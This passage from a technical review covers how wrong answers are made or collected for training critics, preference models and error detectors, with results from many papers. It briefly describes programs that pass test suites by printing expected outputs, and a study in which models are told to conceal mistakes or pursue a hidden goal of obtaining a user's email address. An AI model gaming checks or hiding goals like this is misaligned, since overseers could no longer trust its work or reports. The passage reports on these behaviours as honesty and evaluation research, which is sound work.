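- The agent doesn't notice what is on the screen. A rule makes it type before clicking on the text field, repeat a click, or keep scrolling at the end of a page.
- The agent doesn't recover from a wrong turn. A rule inserts a screen from a similar task and counts every action except "back" as an error.
- The agent stops at the wrong time. A rule ends the task early or adds actions after it is finished.
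- The agent clicks on the wrong thing. A rule moves a correct click to another button or link on the screen.

GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers discarded examples where its judgment contradicted the label. This left about 150,000 errors and 160,000 correct actions. The filter probably also removed some errors that GPT-4o could not recognize.

Wu and colleagues compared two training sets, each with 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 errors. The errors in one set came from the rules, while those in the other were actions that GPT-4o had judged to be wrong. The test consisted of 738 actions that a model had proposed in ordinary tasks and that human experts had labeled.

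| Training | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 58.27% | 66.23 |
| Errors labeled by GPT-4o | 55.42% | 67.33 |
| Errors made by rules | 60.03% | 69.37 |

Training on GPT-4o's labels made the critic less accurate than no added training, though its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose slightly. Training on the rule-made errors produced better results on both measures, but the gain over no added training was only about 13 more correct judgments out of 738. The gain over training on GPT-4o's labels was more convincing, at about 34 judgments.

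GPT-4o's labels were probably poor, since it judged only 62% of the test actions correctly when Wu and colleagues tried it as a critic. The experiment therefore compares reliably labeled artificial errors to unreliably labeled but more natural ones. It doesn't show that artificial errors are better than natural errors labeled by experts.

The critic's accuracy reached 68.02% with the full dataset and a further stage of reinforcement learning. When the critic screened another agent's actions, that agent's success rate on a set of desktop tasks rose from 29.2% to 31.0%.

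### What separates the successes from the failures

These experiments differ in several ways, so no single cause can explain all the results. The evidence is strongest for the importance of real examples, because He and colleagues kept the first phase the same and changed only whether the bugs in the second phase were real. The detector learned what to look for from the inserted bugs, and training on real ones then corrected what it had learned to match bugs in practice. *Synthetic Error Injection* had no such second phase.

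The task also matters, because a critic only has to reject a bad answer, while a model that corrects itself must also produce a better one. Chi and Wang trained reward models on their damaged logic chains and used them to pick the best of eight answers from an ordinary model. Average scores on logic tests rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen2.5-7B. The errors in these answers were natural, so training on damaged chains carried over to natural errors to some extent.

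It carried over less well to a new subject. On a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, the Llama model's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 after training on 5,000 damaged logic chains and to 19.2 after 20,000. The model improved clearly but still performed poorly.

The rules used to damage correct answers need to match the mistakes models make. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), models have more trouble with a program's logic than with its syntax, so a rule that deletes brackets would mostly produce errors they seldom make. Using several rules also helps. *PARALLAX* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations using correct answers damaged in four ways, including swapped names and altered numbers. On a test of common misconceptions, a probe trained on all four kinds of damage scored 0.710, while the best probe trained on only one kind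 scored 0.672.

A large collection of rules can still produce a lopsided mix of errors. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) found that SWE-Smith, a dataset made largely by rules and by models rewriting single functions, contained too many errors in logic and conditions. They instead had an agent add features to software and kept the cases in which it accidentally broke something. These bugs were spread more evenly across types. But a model trained to repair software solved 51.9% of 500 real problems when its extra training examples came from the accidental bugs, and 50.5% when they came from SWE-Smith. The difference is about seven problems, so the lopsided mix did limited harm here.

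A developer needs some real errors to find out which of these cases applies. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an image classifier deliberately trained on correctly labeled synthetic images and wrongly labeled real ones. The classifier did well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, so a test containing only synthetic images would not have revealed the problem.

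A handful of real errors may not be enough to check whether synthetic errors resemble them. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared synthetic false citations with real ones by title length, number of authors and year, and found no significant difference for six of nine types. But it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, too few to tell whether the two groups were alike.

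## Model-generated counterfactuals: wrong answers written on request

A model-generated counterfactual is a wrong version of an answer, written by a language model that was told to make it wrong. The model can misstate an argument or invent a plausible source, which a fixed rule cannot do, although a rule can change a number.

Developers use three variants. In a minimal edit, a model changes a correct answer just enough to make it wrong. A model can also write a whole bad answer. HaluEval, one of the benchmarks that *Mycelium* reviews, contains false answers that its builders generated with a model and then filtered. Other developers don't request an error and instead use a weaker model's ordinary answer as the rejected half of a preference pair. Any mistake in that answer is strictly a natural error of another model. A model that writes a falsehood on instruction is doing what it was told,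 so the result is a doubtful example of deception.

In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) used two of these variants to train models to extract the statements on which two accounts of an event agree or conflict. In each pair, the chosen answer was the correct extraction, and the rejected one came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When that model gave no suitable answer, they generated a wrong one with a similar length and structure. Training directly on the correct extractions helped more than training on the pairs.

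*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a model can improve from pairs in which even the chosen answer is weak, because it learns from the difference between the two answers. The weaker model's answer therefore has to be reliably worse than the chosen one, in a way that the developer wants to correct.

### A minimal edit worked through

In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) made 30,000 preference pairs for models that answer questions about images. One question asks how many planes a picture shows, and the correct answer is "There are four planes visible in the image." The researchers gave GPT-4o the question, this answer and instructions for adding errors to answers about counting. It changed "four" to "six" and nothing else. GPT-4o didn't need to see the picture because the correct answer already gave the number.

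The researchers contrast this edit, which introduces an error and changes nothing else, with two less useful wrong answers. One gives the number as seven and adds that each plane is leaving a white trail. The other, "Five planes can be seen in the image," changes the sentence structure as well as the number.

The reason this matters is visible in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on preference pairs. For each pair, DPO minimizes

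loss = −log σ(α(Δ_model − Δ_reference))

where Δ = log P(chosen answer) − log P(rejected answer). The reference is the model as it was before this training, α is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. In the "four" and "six" pair, the words before the number are identical and cancel out, and the words after it are about equally likely in both answers. This leaves

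Δ ≈ log P("four") − log P("six")

so the model can reduce the loss mainly by changing how likely it is to give each number. In the pair with the white trails, Δ also includes the extra words. The model can reduce the loss by making long descriptions less likely, without getting any better at counting.

A pair whose answers differ in length or style also stops being useful sooner. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−α(Δ_model − Δ_reference)), which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.02 once the scaled difference reaches 4. A model that has learned to reject long answers will therefore learn little more about the facts from a pair whose wrong answer is longer.

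Wadhawan and colleagues observed this pattern when they compared their dataset with two others. A model trained on POVID, whose rejected answers came from GPT-4V, soon ranked every training pair correctly, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to length and style. A model trained on SIMA had the opposite problem and ranked only about half of the pairs correctly. Both answers in each SIMA pair come from the same model, and about 20% of the pairs are duplicates. Accuracy on the researchers' own pairs rose more gradually than on POVID. Turning one answer into the other took an average of 6 word changes in their dataset, compared with 30 to 97 in four others.

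Training on these pairs beat the alternatives on eight of ten benchmarks. The average gain over the original models was 6.5% for the oldest of three model families and 1.5% for the newest. Training on only the correct answers made the models worse, so the improvement came from the contrast with the wrong ones. Hossain and Karmaker found the reverse, probably because their model was learning an unfamiliar task from the correct answers, while the models here could already answer questions about images.

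Developers can also make close pairs by improving an answer rather than adding errors to it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) starts with the model's own answer and has a second model improve it with as few changes as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer, so any error in it is one the model made on its own.

### Lessons from human-written counterfactuals

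Before language models could write counterfactuals, researchers paid people to write them. Workers changed a labeled text just enough to reverse its label. For example, a worker might turn "a gripping film" into "a tedious film". Because the rest of the text stayed the same, a classifier trained on both versions was supposed to learn which words determined the label.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested training on edited examples for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The edited examples helped, but no more than a similar number of ordinary ones, and they sometimes made the model less robust on tests designed to be difficult. The paper still recommends edited examples for testing, where experts can aim them at a particular weakness.

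*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers an explanation. In its mathematical model, edits work well if they change every feature that determines the label, but workers who follow simple patterns change only some of them. If workers always replace the adjectives in film reviews, a classifier will rely too much on adjectives and may overlook a sentence like "I left after twenty minutes." The paper also found such incomplete edits in real datasets.

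Model-written edits improved on this in some respects. *CORE* (2022) had GPT-3 edit texts using related passages from other documents. The edits were more varied, and classifiers trained on them did better on unfamiliar data than those trained with other methods. However, the edits did not always reverse the label, and the paper suggests having people check them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that training on looser rewrites instead of minimal edits made models better at judging the sentiment of unfamiliar texts.

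This last result comes from training classifiers on separately labeled texts, where more varied writing helps, so it need not contradict the case for close pairs. DPO compares two answers directly, so any extra difference between them can become a shortcut. A developer can keep the answers in each pair close and still vary the errors from one pair to the next. Models may not vary the errors unless prompted to. Wadhawan and colleagues kept a list of common replacements for colors, numbers and details in captions, and told GPT-4o not to reuse them.

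### When the request doesn't produce an error

A model can follow the request and still write an acceptable answer. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked answers that a model had damaged for their study of user feedback, 92.2% of 64 technical answers were invalid, but only 59.4% of 32 creative ones were. Replacing the name of a software library usually breaks the code, whereas a story may be just as good if its hero has a different name. Reviewers found that 97% of 500 *VaPR* pairs met the criteria. This fits the same explanation, since questions about the contents of a picture usually have a right answer.

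In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models to insert three types of error into good answers: incorrect facts or calculations, faulty logic, and hallucinations. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked whether the requested type was present. It found hallucinations in 47,069 of the rewritten answers, compared with 6,515 of the original rejected answers. If it checked one answer for each of the roughly 64,000 prompts, it failed to find the requested type of error in 26% to 32% of cases, though it may have missed some errors that were there.

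Filters can discard failed edits, but they have to test for the right property. *HalluPeer* used a model to insert false statements into reviews of scientific papers, and discarded a new sentence if it meant the same as the old one. But a new sentence can differ in meaning and still be true of the paper, and this filter would keep it as an error.

### How wrong the answer should be

Rao and colleagues started with an existing preference dataset in which many rejected answers were about as good as the chosen ones. They had each model damage the chosen answers, then trained it on the results with KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven tests was 64.3 before training, 65.7 after training with the original rejected answers, and 70.2 after training with the damaged ones.

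In a separate experiment, they varied how many errors the damaged answers contained, without specifying the type:

| Rejected answers | Average of seven tests | Common misconceptions | School math |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 64.3 | 42.4 | 72.5 |
| Few errors | 66.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| A moderate number | 67.4 | 52.3 | 67.6 |
| Many errors | 68.5 | 55.6 | 70.8 |
| Almost entirely wrong | 64.4 | 45.7 | 62.1 |

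Answers with many errors, which the paper calls "major", produced the highest average. Almost entirely wrong answers were nearly useless, probably because a model can reject them without identifying any particular mistake, just as it can reject an answer for being too long. The differences between neighboring levels are small, except for a drop of about four points at the last level.

The best level also depends on the subject. Every level lowered the school math score, while the score on a harder math test improved most with only a few errors. Naming the types of error worked better overall. An equal mix of the three types produced the average of 70.2 and raised the school math score to 75.4.

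### Wrong for one prompt, right for another

Some answers are wrong only because of what the prompt asked. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for an answer in Chinese with exactly two bullet points, to which a model gives a fluent, accurate answer with three. If this answer is always the rejected one in the training data, the trained model may become less likely to use three bullet points even when someone asks for them. The same risk applies to Lambert's goldfish poem, which is bad only under the stricter prompt, and to any other counterfactual that breaks an instruction without stating anything false.

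Wang and colleagues' solution is to use the same two answers twice. They first collect answers from the model that meet some of a prompt's requirements but not all. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives a hint, and the original model uses it to write a corrected answer. Gemini then writes a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies. This makes two preference pairs:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
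|---|---|---|
| Original: use two bullet points | Two bullet points | Three bullet points |
| New: use three bullet points | Three bullet points | Two bullet points |

The failed answers are natural errors, so only the new prompt is written on request. The researchers excluded answers with factual or mathematical mistakes, unsafe content or missing material, because a different prompt should not make such answers acceptable. They ended up with 1,443 pairs using original prompts and 282 using new ones.

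On pairs kept out of training, the model's accuracy at ranking the answers under the new prompts rose from 6.8% to 62.3%, and it still ranked them correctly under the original prompts. In a test of multilingual conversations, the model's score on the third turn fell from 69.5 to 66.1 after training only on pairs with the original prompts, but rose to 70.5 after training on pairs with both the original and new prompts. The benefit is less certain for single instructions. Wang and colleagues report an advantage of about three points on one standard test in their main run, but only about one point when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

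### Traces of the writing model

As with the bugs that contractors inserted, a detector may learn to recognize the writing model's edits instead of the errors. Some traces of editing, such as a change in length, are easy to find. In Rao and colleagues' data, answers with inserted hallucinations were often noticeably shorter than the originals. Wadhawan and colleagues report that the rejected answer was longer in 79% of their pairs, though by only about one token (a word or part of a word).

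*HalluPeer* trained a detector, based on Qwen3-32B, on false statements that Qwen3-32B had inserted into human-written reviews. To check whether the detector relied on traces left by that model, the paper then tested it on false statements inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The detector's F1 score for whole reviews fell by at most 2 points with Mistral's errors and rose slightly with Llama's, so it did not depend on patterns specific to Qwen's errors. But all three models followed the same editing procedure and had drafted the list of error types together, so the test can't rule out traces that any model would leave when following this procedure.

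In the test on 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS conference, the detector caught all 20 that two experts had marked as containing false statements about the paper. The false-positive rate of 22.1% refers to the other 1,141 reviews, so it corresponds to 252 false alarms:

precision = 20 / (20 + 252) ≈ 7.4%

| Detector | Genuine cases found, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
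| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained model found all 20 cases, but the untrained model found 19, so the main benefit of training was 85 fewer false alarms. With only 20 cases, even a detector that catches 86% of such errors would find them all about once in 20 tries.

As with the bug detectors, precision is low mainly because errors are rare. On a balanced set it would be about 82%. But the detector also raised false alarms more often on real reviews than on artificial data, where its results for the same conference imply a false alarm rate of about 13%. One cause was that reviewers sometimes repeat a paper's exaggerated claims, which the detector attributes to the reviewer. Experts checked 200 of the detector's warnings from a larger set of real reviews and confirmed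 11.

The detector could still be useful for screening, because it cut the reviews to read from 1,161 to 272 without losing a genuine case. Claude Opus 4.7 was far more precise without any training on these errors, but it missed three cases. Because the genuine errors were made by human reviewers, the result is good evidence that what the detector learned from model-written errors carries over to human ones, but it does not show how well the detector would find the mistakes a model makes when it writes a review.

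A similar experiment with images shows a larger loss. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector to find false details in images that software had restored from incomplete measurements. The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random faulty image above a random good one, was 0.91 for artificial errors that contradicted the measurements, 0.77 for artificial errors consistent with them, and 0.73 for real errors.

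A writing model that never changes can also be a problem because, according to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a detector gradually learns its patterns and then stops improving. The paper proposes training the writer alongside the detector so that the writer's errors keep changing. Wallace and colleagues applied the same principle by retraining the model that their workers were trying to fool.

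### Errors the writing model doesn't know about

A model can write something false on purpose only if it can tell what is true. If a developer asks for a right and a wrong answer about Australia's capital, a model that mistakes Sydney for the capital may label Sydney right and Canberra wrong. Starting from a verified answer prevents this, but it doesn't help the model identify its other mistakes. If a model treats an incorrect use of a software library as correct, it will make that mistake in ordinary code but is unlikely to offer it when someone asks for a bug.

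Contractors who insert bugs have the same limitation, but a model that writes wrong answers is more likely to overlook the same errors as the model the developer wants to correct, especially when the two are the same, as in *SeaPO*. Adding a model as a checker may not help much, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a link between failing to fix an error and misjudging its repair.

The list of error types can also be too narrow. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their three types leave out grammar and safety and may miss less common errors. *HalluPeer* lists 265 concepts, but it kept a concept from the main model only if another model had proposed a similar one. This removed odd or redundant concepts, and probably also some real errors that only one model had proposed. The paper also says that changing one sentence at a time may not reproduce mistakes that develop gradually through a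 complicated argument.

Using a more capable model to write the errors helps up to a point. When Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on errors written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 42.4 to 44.8. The score reached 60.2 when they trained it on errors it had written itself, and errors from a 72-billion-parameter model gave no higher score on that test. The smallest model may have learned too little to write convincing falsehoods.

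These results show that the choice of writer matters, but finding which natural errors a writer misses would take a coverage test like the one in *Synthetic Error Injection*.

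## Whether the errors should be the model's own

A developer who collects the target model's own mistakes doesn't have to guess which ones a model asked to write mistakes would leave out. Collecting them takes the least work on tasks where a program can check the answers.

### Letting a program mark the failures

The developer samples several answers to each task, and a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker marks each one right or wrong. The failures are natural and on-policy, and no person has to find them. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can use the marks directly, making the correct samples more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. For preference training, the developer pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same task.

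*Q-Reflector* (2026) gives a small example. Its model judges a computer action from screenshots taken before and after it. The researchers sampled five responses for each of 880 actions, compared each verdict with a checked label, and paired up to two wrong responses per action with right ones. This gave 559 pairs, so at least 321 actions gave none. An action gave no pair if its label was in dispute, or if the model's usable responses were all right or all wrong.

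If p is the model's chance of being right and the samples are independent, the chance that n samples include both a right and a wrong answer is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that five independent samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 94% when p is 0.5, but only 23% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. A mistake that the model makes every time never enters a pair unless the developer gets the correct answer from somewhere else.

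Such extremes are common. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 24 answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to each of 16,254 math problems. The model got all 24 right on 19% of the problems and at most one right on 37%. Judging by the paper's figures, the checker could not find a final answer in about 78% of the failures. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so many of these were probably cut off before the model finished. Unfinished answers count as errors but teach the model little about mathematics.

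Programs can't reliably grade many kinds of work, such as condolence letters or career advice, so automatically labeled errors come mostly from mathematics, code and questions with short answers.

A check may also cover only the end of an answer. A model can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and a check against an answer key will pass the solution. *Q-Reflector* compares only verdicts and warns that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. A response with faulty reasoning can therefore become the chosen half of a pair, and training then makes that reasoning more likely.

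Some outputs pass the check without doing the task. A program that prints the expected results of the visible tests will pass them all and fail on any other input. The wrong programs that fooled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were a milder case. Sampling more answers doesn't expose these errors, because the check marks all such outputs as correct.

### The argument for on-policy errors

Errors that are easy to collect may not be the most useful for training. The usual argument for using a model's own errors is that training on a negative example makes the model less likely to produce that output, which changes little if the model would never have produced it. On this view, developers should train on errors the model actually makes. Lambert calls this an important assumption in collecting preference data, but says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

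The DPO loss helps to test the argument. Grouped by answer, it is −log σ(α(r_chosen − r_rejected)), where r = log P_model(answer) − log P_reference(answer) is how much training has raised an answer's log probability. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, give the resulting update, which is proportional to

ασ(−α(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × (∇log P(chosen) − ∇log P(rejected))

Here ∇ is the change in the model's parameters that raises the quantity after it fastest. The first factor sets the size of the update and starts at α/2 for every pair, however unlikely the rejected answer is.

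Suppose a model asked for the capital of Turkey answers Istanbul 60% of the time, Ankara 30%, Izmir 9.99% and Lima 0.01%. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. One training step adds 1 to the score of the chosen answer and subtracts 1 from the score of the rejected one.

| Answer | Before | After choosing Ankara over Istanbul | After choosing Ankara over Lima |
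|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara (correct) | 30% | 72% | 54% |
| Istanbul | 60% | 19% | 40% |
| Izmir | 9.99% | 9% | 7% |
| Lima | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.002% |

With Lima as the rejected answer, Ankara gains much less. A step of the same size toward Ankara alone, with no rejected answer, would have brought Ankara to about 59% and Istanbul to 32%, so rejecting Lima was slightly worse than rejecting nothing. A developer who watched only the loss would think the two pairs were equally useful, because r_chosen − r_rejected rises from 0 to 2 for both.

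The example depends on how likely the model is to give the wrong answer, not on who wrote it. *P²-DPO* (2026) defines an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability. By that definition, "Istanbul" is on-policy for this model even if the developer copied it from another chatbot.

The chosen answer can also be too unfamiliar to the model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using refusals written by people to train a model to refuse unsafe requests. The model assigned these refusals a low probability, and it began to refuse too often and lost other abilities. Training on refusals that the model itself had written under a special instruction avoided both problems.

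### Harm from pushing down unlikely answers

The second premise understates the problem, because suppressing an unlikely answer can make the model worse. Lowering one answer's probability raises the combined probability of the others, and the update raises each one's score in proportion to the probability it already has. A step of the same size against Lima alone raises Istanbul, the most likely wrong answer, from 60% to 68% and lowers Ankara, the correct answer, from 30% to 25%. The same step against Istanbul alone would bring Istanbul and Ankara each to about 44%.

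In the table, the push toward Ankara has an equal and opposite side effect, so the two side effects cancel and the scores of Istanbul and Izmir don't change. In longer answers, the chosen and rejected texts soon differ, so the model predicts each next word from different preceding words and the side effects only partly cancel. Mouiche and Bahi, following earlier researchers, call the result the squeezing effect. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on a public set of Anthropic's preference pairs. The log probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.4, but that of the chosen answers also fell by 11.9, which makes a chosen answer about 150,000 times less likely. The log probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.6, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9.

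Mouiche and Bahi then changed the training to push less against a rejected answer once it had become unlikely. The chosen answers now gained 1.2 to 1.3, and unrelated answers fell by only 1.4 to 3.9. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew less than before, so a developer who judged the training by that gap would have preferred the earlier, more harmful version.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the squeezing effect to "easy" negatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that using a model's own answers as the rejected ones reduces the effect, because they are already likely under the model. For off-policy pairs, it tests making the rejected answers more likely through ordinary training before DPO, and finds that other answers then lose probability more slowly. When Mouiche and Bahi tried this, unrelated answers fell less, by 20.3, but the chosen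 answers fell as far as before.

### Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy pairs

The theory favors errors the model is likely to make, but results from experiments with real models are more mixed. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO, either on existing answers from other models or on new answers from the model being trained. The same preference model labeled both sets. The table shows the change in each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers, in percentage points.

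| Model | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round of off-policy training | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | +0.16 | −1.60 |

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training. A weak model rarely produces a good answer, so comparing its own answers teaches it little about what people prefer. It needs varied examples from other sources. A stronger model gains more from high-quality answers, which it can produce itself.

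To test whether quality matters apart from whether the answers are the model's own, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the existing off-policy answers but less varied. In the first round, these helped about as much as Zephyr's own answers (+5.41). After a round of off-policy training, Llama-3's answers raised the win rate by 8.55 points, compared with 12.51 for Zephyr's own. Quality therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the advantage of on-policy pairs.

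Developers can estimate which stage a model is in by using a preference model to compare the model's answers with the existing ones. If the existing answers usually win, the developer should train on those first. This rule picked the better source in eight of nine cases in the main experiment.

These pairs differed in both their chosen and their rejected answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the errors. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the two answers separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. On the larger of their two datasets, they kept the best answer as the chosen one and tried four levels of quality for the rejected one. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they instead kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%.

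Pan and colleagues also prove that if the rejected answers are fresh samples from the model being trained, DPO is approximately the same as ordinary training on the chosen answers, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In their experiment, the two methods had similar win rates, 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for ordinary training. This suggests that using the model's own samples as rejected answers may add little.

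But the proof assumes that nobody has selected the samples for being wrong. A model's samples contain each answer in proportion to its probability, so the pushes against them cancel out on average. In the example about Turkey, 30% of the rejected answers would be Ankara, which is correct. If a checker first removes the correct answers, all the pushes fall on errors and no longer cancel. The result is a reason to label a model's answers before rejecting them.

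*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Pengwei Sun, 2026) proposes a method that skips this labeling. It penalizes the reference model's most likely answer, but only while the model still ranks the pair's rejected answer above the chosen one. Win rates improved by about 4% to 5% relative to the baselines, so some unlabeled answers can be useful negatives. But the method will sometimes penalize a good answer.

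A small share of on-policy negatives, which are rejected answers from the model itself, may be enough. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy this way, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and accuracy on school math rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. Raising the share to 20% gave no further gain. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points at both shares. When the chosen answers were poor, the same change raised the win rate by only about two points.

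*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rejected answers dominate the loss, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. But a rejected answer can strongly affect the model's probabilities even if replacing it with another bad answer makes little difference to a benchmark. Limiting the influence of rejected answers improved results in the paper, which fits the evidence on squeezing.

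Developers who already have off-policy pairs can also reweight them. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes a method called WPO, which gives more influence to pairs that the current model is likely to generate. This provides some of the benefits of on-policy data without new answers or labels, but it can't add an error that the dataset lacks.

### Which wrong answer to add

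Pan and colleagues graded wrong answers by overall quality, while Cheng and colleagues looked at what was wrong with them. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two correct solutions to each math problem and added wrong solutions, all from the same larger model. They scored the trained model by its average share of correct answers on four tests.

| Wrong solutions added per problem | Average score |
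|---|---|
| None | 43.16% |
| One | 44.56% |
| Two | 44.11% |
| One, nearly correct | 45.18% |
| One, clearly invalid | 42.64% |
| One, with a readable final answer | 44.80% |
| One, without a readable final answer | 43.19% |

Adding a second wrong solution slightly lowered the score. Choosing a nearly correct solution instead of a clearly invalid one raised it by 2.5 points. A nearly correct solution has one local mistake in a largely valid argument, so the model can learn from it where a good argument fails. Using clearly invalid solutions was worse than using none. Similarly, Rao and colleagues found that almost entirely wrong answers were nearly useless.

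These comparisons used a single random seed. In the main experiments, five seeds gave almost identical averages, so the gap between the two kinds of wrong solution is probably not due to chance.

The added errors were off-policy, and the model was also learning from 40 of its own answers per problem. Its own errors therefore did not make another model's nearly correct ones redundant. The researchers did not report how much probability Qwen3-1.7B assigned to each kind of wrong solution. If it assigned more to the nearly correct ones, the result would also fit the argument for using errors that a model might plausibly make.

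A model's own answers can also remain useful after the model has changed. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the latest round of answers generated during training, the average score was 43.07%. Keeping all earlier rounds as well raised it to 44.56%, although the older answers were no longer strictly on-policy.

### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

Errors from elsewhere can work better when a developer wants a model to become more honest in general. In an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied self-report fine-tuning. The model first answers a factual question, wrongly in half of the examples, and then answers truthfully when the user asks whether it lied. The aim is for this honesty to carry over to other situations, such as revealing a hidden goal.

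The researchers sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question in a multiple-choice test and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. They trained one version of the model to admit wrong answers it had never given in those samples, and another to admit its own wrong answers to the same questions. The wording and format were identical for both.

The version trained on answers it never gives was more honest in new situations. In one test, the researchers attributed a right or wrong answer to the model, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked it whether the answer was truthful. This version confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the version trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, the same as for the untrained model. The gap between the two versions was even larger when the model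 played a tutor with a secret goal, such as getting the user's email address, and then had to disclose that goal.

But the more honest version also became much less accurate. On new factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own mistakes. The post reports the original model's error rate on these questions as 9% in its results but essentially 0% in its introduction. The earlier recipe for self-report training led to a similar error rate of 43%.

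This is consistent with the argument about DPO. DPO makes a rejected answer less likely, whereas self-report training teaches the model to give the wrong answer and then admit that it is wrong. According to Chaurasia and colleagues, the technique does not work unless the model learns to give the wrong answer first. Learning to give answers it would never otherwise give damages the model's accuracy, while learning to repeat its own mistakes changes little. The researchers therefore consider the original technique suitable for auditing a model, but not for training one that people will use.

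The researchers tested two explanations for the difference in honesty and found support for neither. The first was that a model believes its own mistakes, so training on them does not teach it to confess something it knows is false. If so, mistakes the model rarely makes should work better as training data than those it makes often. But mistakes that appeared in an average of 13% of samples led to nearly the same disclosure of hidden goals as mistakes that appeared in an average of 65%. The test was small, however, and even the rarer mistakes were ones the model sometimes made.

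The second explanation was that the model had learned only to reject its own answers, in which case it should not reject wrong answers from elsewhere. Both versions rejected 89% of those. The version trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other version, yet it was less honest in new situations.

Chaurasia and colleagues now suspect that a model generalizes better when its reports match what its behavior suggests it believes, but they could not examine GPT-4.1's internal activity to test this. They used one model and mostly one random seed, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere. Their results still show that a test close to the training data can be misleading, because both versions of the model confessed reliably until the researchers told them to conceal their mistakes.

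### Detectors need the errors they will meet

Training a detector does not change the model it monitors, so the argument about lowering the probability of errors does not apply. The detector needs training examples that resemble the errors it must find. If it monitors one model, that model's own errors are the obvious choice, but if it screens text from many models, it needs errors from several of them.

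Even a model's own errors can be an unrepresentative sample. *Mycelium*, an October 2026 study of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, describes how the collection method affects the mix of errors. Natural benchmarks are closest to ordinary use, but their builders cannot control which errors appear, and the mix varies between models. Semi-natural benchmarks contain real mistakes made under conditions that encourage them. One of these, HaluEval-Wild, selects real user requests likely to cause failures, so it overrepresents the errors those requests provoke.

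*Mycelium* warns that success on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, but does not measure the loss. Comparing published scores would not measure it either, because scores also depend on how they are calculated, as the paper's own experiment shows. People highlighted the false parts of 154 model outputs, and the researchers compared each person's highlights with those of the others, first counting only the text that a majority had marked and then everything that anyone had marked. This change lowered the score from 0.288 to 0.071 when the start and end of an error had to match exactly, but raised it from 0.410 to 0.750 when a highlight only had to lie inside a marked passage.

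The same highlights scored higher or lower depending on the scoring rule. A detector may therefore score higher on a synthetic benchmark than on a natural one because of the rule or the labels rather than the kind of error. A fair comparison would change only how the errors arose.

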